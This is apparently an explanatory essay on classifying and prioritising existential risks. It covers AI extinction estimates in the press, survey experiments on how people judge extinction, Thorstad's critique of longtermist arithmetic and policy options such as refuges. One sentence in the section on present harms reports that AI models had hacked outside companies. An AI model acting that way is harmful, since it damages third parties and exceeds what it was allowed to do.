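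People in the AI industry also say different things about the risks. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who gives AI a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies. He says in RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) that "part of big AI says these risks are fake". A company might exaggerate the danger to attract investors, but it might equally play it down to avoid regulation. Coxon wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe, though outsiders can't easily check this.

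Marcus makes the second version of the argument, which doesn't depend on the companies being insincere. He accepts that at least some of them really believe in the danger, but he complains that a decade of such talk has made them wealthier and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. Warnings may well have helped convince investors that AI would matter. But investors also had growing sales and abilities to go on, and Marcus doesn't show how much of the money the warnings brought in. Even if he could, that would be a reason to change how people talk about the risk, but it wouldn't show how large the risk is.

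### Whether it distracts from present harms

Another common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, PNAS, 2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

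The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms to begin with. Worrying more about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the short term.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading some headlines. They couldn't show whether months of heavy coverage would have a different effect, or whether legislators, who can pass only so many laws, would neglect discrimination while they debated extinction. Newspapers have limited space too, but the September coverage sometimes discussed extinction and present problems together. The CBS News article about Hubinger's estimate also reported that AI models had hacked outside companies, and that Anthropic had not shared its latest model with safety testers outside the United States.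 One article proves little, but critics who say that doom talk crowds out present problems need evidence of their own, and the best experiments so far suggest that it doesn't.

### Rewriting a headline

The Tom's Hardware headline was the most complete of those that reported Hubinger's estimate, so it needs the least repair. It began "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' in the next 10 years" and attributed this to an Anthropic safety researcher. A more accurate version would be:

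*One Anthropic researcher personally puts the chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036 at over 10%*

The new headline gives the end state as "kills everyone" and drops the ambiguous "could". "By 2036" gives a date that will still be clear to someone who finds the article years later. "Future AI" shows that the estimate covers only one cause of extinction and that Hubinger wasn't talking about today's chatbots. "One" and "personally" prevent readers from taking the estimate for Anthropic's official position or a study's result. The new headline is also a word shorter than the part it replaces.

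## Choosing a response that fits the category

The category of a disaster affects how far people can rely on recovery. After a flood or an ordinary pandemic, survivors rebuild, outsiders send help, and governments correct some of their mistakes before the next one. None of this works after extinction or a permanent loss of control, so prevention matters much more. The category also affects which losses count, because in an existential catastrophe humanity would lose the centuries that might have followed.

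### Expected deaths and future generations

Suppose a government can remove one of two dangers at the same cost. One has a 1 percent chance of killing 10 percent of humanity, after which the survivors would recover. The other has a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the expected deaths are:

- recoverable disaster: 1% × 830 million = 8.3 million
- extinction: 0.01% × 8.3 billion = 830,000

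If only people alive today count, the expected loss from the recoverable disaster is 8.3 million, ten times that from the extinction danger. But extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. If *F* is the number of those people, and each counts as much as someone alive today, the expected loss from the extinction danger is 0.01% × (8.3 billion + *F*). That exceeds the expected loss from the recoverable disaster once *F* is more than about 75 billion.

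| Future people if humanity survives | Expected loss from the extinction danger | Worse danger |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 830,000 | Recoverable disaster |
| 30 billion | 3.8 million | Recoverable disaster |
| 75 billion | 8.3 million | About equal |
| 10 million billion (10¹⁶) | 1 trillion | Extinction |

The 30 billion is the upper end of a population projection that Thorstad (2023) cites in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The 10¹⁶ is Bostrom's figure for a billion people living on Earth for another billion years.

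Philosophers dispute whether missing births belong in the sum. Some hold that making existing people happier is good but creating new happy people is neutral, which would remove *F* from the sum. Others count future lives but disagree about how many there will be.

The smaller disaster might also reduce the future population. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) describes work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden on standard population models. In these models, a disaster that destroys equal shares of the world's people and its capital, such as buildings and machines, leaves the population permanently smaller by the same share. A war that destroyed 10 percent of both would then also eliminate 10 percent of *F*, and the danger of such a war would stay ten times as bad as the extinction danger however large *F* was. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their calculations at face value,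 because the models are highly simplified. But extinction comes out worse in the table only if the population recovers from the smaller disaster.

### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Parfit raises the same issue by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. The first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill about 83 million more. Someone who counts only deaths must therefore consider the difference between peace and the first war 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

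Parfit considered the second difference much greater, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe that killed either 80 or 100 percent of people, choosing 80 instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked these two outcomes and "no catastrophe" from best to worst. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

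Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

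Parfit guessed right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, which would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. The sterilization version had a similar effect in Britain, but the American result was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues also think people overlook the long-term consequences, since reminding people of them changed the answers in both countries.

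The reminder prompted people to think, but it also added information that wasn't in the basic question, namely that humanity could recover from the 80 percent catastrophe. Anyone who had assumed that the survivors would never rebuild had a good reason to see little difference between 80 and 100 percent. The version with the happy future assumes a world without war, crime or sadness, which no real decision can guarantee.

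Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who were asked the basic question and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad. Specialists and the public may therefore disagree about how much to spend on preventing a disaster even when they agree on the facts about it.

People's priorities also seem hard to shift. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But when another group ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment, considering a danger to a city of one million first lowered the median chance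 of extinction that people thought would be enough to make it the top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent. Yet these people gave extinction no more priority over other issues than people who hadn't done the exercise.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

In a 2024 paper in *Ethics*, Thorstad argues that people who count future generations usually overstate the value of reducing existential risk. He accepts for the sake of argument that additional happy lives make the world better, and he considers only extinction. He has also criticized estimates of the risks themselves.

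One mistake is to confuse cumulative risk, the chance of extinction over humanity's whole future, with the risk in each century. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This treats the cut as a 1 in 100 million chance of getting the entire billion-year future. To have even that chance of lasting 10 million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk in each one down to about 1.84 in a million (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6, a small slip):

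(1 − 0.00000184)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 in 100 million

That is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have much less influence over the millions of centuries that might follow.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagined a $250 billion program that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by one hundredth of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with 10 billion people, or 10¹⁶ years of life. In the most favorable version of their model, the biological risk is 2 percent per century and the program costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20 percent per century and a program that works only in the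 present one:

1. The program cuts the biological risk from 2 to 1.98 percent, so it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction this century.
2. At a 20 percent risk per century, if humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, including this one.
3. With 10 billion people, five centuries contain 5 trillion years of life.
4. A 1 in 5,000 chance of 5 trillion years is worth 1 billion years, so each costs $250.

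This is 2,000 times the original cost and more than the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad takes as typical of the best global health charities. If the program lowered biological risk in every future century too, the cost would be about $50, so the comparison depends on how long the benefits last.

Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another will probably destroy it soon afterwards. In this calculation, if the biological risk is 0.5 percent, the program costs $1,000 per year of life when the total risk is 20 percent per century, but only $50 when it is 1 percent. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* explores this effect with other models. Campaigners who say that humanity faces doom from every direction may therefore weaken the case for preventing any one disaster. They can avoid this by adopting the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon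 fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

The third mistake is to ignore population dynamics. Bostrom multiplied the number of people the Earth could support by how long it could support them, but people may choose to have fewer children. The world's birth rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the level that keeps a population steady. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the rate settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, the recoverable disaster in the earlier comparison remains the worse danger even if every future life counts fully.

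### Replies to Thorstad

Several critics accept that these corrections matter but think they still leave an enormous number of expected lives. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever become almost completely safe, and a 10 percent chance that it would survive long enough to do so. Together, these odds would reduce the value of preventing extinction only a hundredfold, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people. Chappell argues more generally that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

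A much smaller chance would be enough to make extinction the worse of the two dangers. Someone who gives Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives a probability of 1 in 130,000, and assumes no future people otherwise, still expects about 77 billion of them, which is just enough.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* objects to treating the risk as constant. At Stern's assumed risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that rate was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Humanity might also face some dangers only once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, whereas a nuclear war could happen in any year while the weapons exist.

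In a discussion started by Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the population projection. He argued that birth rates would eventually recover through selection, as people inclined to have more children make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already answered this objection in his paper, noting that birth rates are also falling in the most fertile groups and that children don't reliably share their parents' wish for a large family.

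Thorstad answered Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog *Reflective Altruism*. He argues that being able to describe a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time, is no reason to give it a 1 percent chance. The safe future his critics rely on requires the risk to be high now, fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. He doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves even a 1 in 100,000 chance. Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about what is plausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't require only his opponents to justify their probabilities.

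Chappell is right that an unlikely future can dominate an expected-value calculation. But the choice between the two dangers then depends on whether a probability that nobody can measure is above or below 1 in 130,000. Anyone who uses future generations to justify a priority should at least state how many people they are assuming and how likely they think that future is.

### Calling a recoverable disaster existential

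The wrong label can encourage fatalism. Someone who believes that a nuclear war would kill everyone has no reason to plan for survivors, although emergency food supplies could save a great many people if smoke dimmed the sun. Carl Shulman thinks such measures are more likely to succeed than Rodriguez assumed when she estimated 5.5 billion famine deaths, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

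Most people don't seem fatalistic about extinction in general. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But participants in another survey rated ordinary citizens least able to help and governments most able. Neither survey tested how people react to being told that a particular disaster will kill everyone.

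The existential label can also justify almost any sacrifice. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recalls Bostrom's view that, for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. A government that valued each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, could justify spending $70 trillion on that reduction, roughly twice America's annual output.

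Shulman and Thornley warn against applying ordinary spending thresholds to future lives. A government that put future generations first might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world. They expect most citizens to reject such a policy. If the disaster was in fact recoverable, people would have made these sacrifices to protect a future that was not at risk. Extreme measures can also do lasting harm. Fear of overpopulation, for example, contributed to forced sterilizations. Cremer and Kemp want the field to account for such dangers.

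### Calling an existential risk merely catastrophic

When a danger gets a milder label, it can end up being no one's responsibility. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have reason to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain from preventing a disaster that most voters have never thought about. As a partial remedy, a 2022 Senate bill proposed requiring the president to set up a committee of government agencies to deal with global catastrophic risk.

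National budgets create a similar problem, because a government that treats an existential risk as one more national disaster leaves most of the people at risk out of its calculation. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate that lowering the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points over a decade is worth at least $646 billion to the United States. If this cost $1 trillion, the country would have reason to refuse, but it would be worthwhile for several countries that shared the cost.

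An institution may also prepare for the wrong outcome. California's definition of catastrophic AI risk starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. A company could plan thoroughly for incidents of that size without asking whether people could regain control after a larger one. An emergency agency that acts only after casualties would not respond if people lost control of their future without violence.

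### Precautions that hold under either label

Disease surveillance is worth paying for whether or not a pandemic could end humanity. Shulman and Thornley recommend testing wastewater for unfamiliar germs, along with safer laboratories, better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics like it have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 percent. Cutting that to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost.

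They make a similar case for a wider package, costing up to $400 billion over a decade, that includes AI safety research and efforts to prevent nuclear war. If it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit to Americans alive today would be about $517 billion, even without counting later generations or other countries. But the 0.1 is a judgment, and below about 0.08 the package would cost those Americans more than it was worth to them. The risk they start from may also be too high, because they treat Ord's estimates of existential risk from AI and engineered pandemics as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, although his definition includes outcomes in which people survive.

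The priority of nuclear war depends more on how it is classified. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. Someone whose main aim is to save lives would give nuclear war a high priority, while someone concerned only with existential risk might move some funding from it to AI and engineered pandemics. The difference in priority is smaller than you would expect from those percentages, because a nuclear war could leave humanity less able to survive another catastrophe.

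The case for refuges depends more on how a catastrophe is classified than the case for any other response does. Refuges are well-stocked shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. They would save hardly anyone alive today, so they would rank low in ordinary disaster planning, but they might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.
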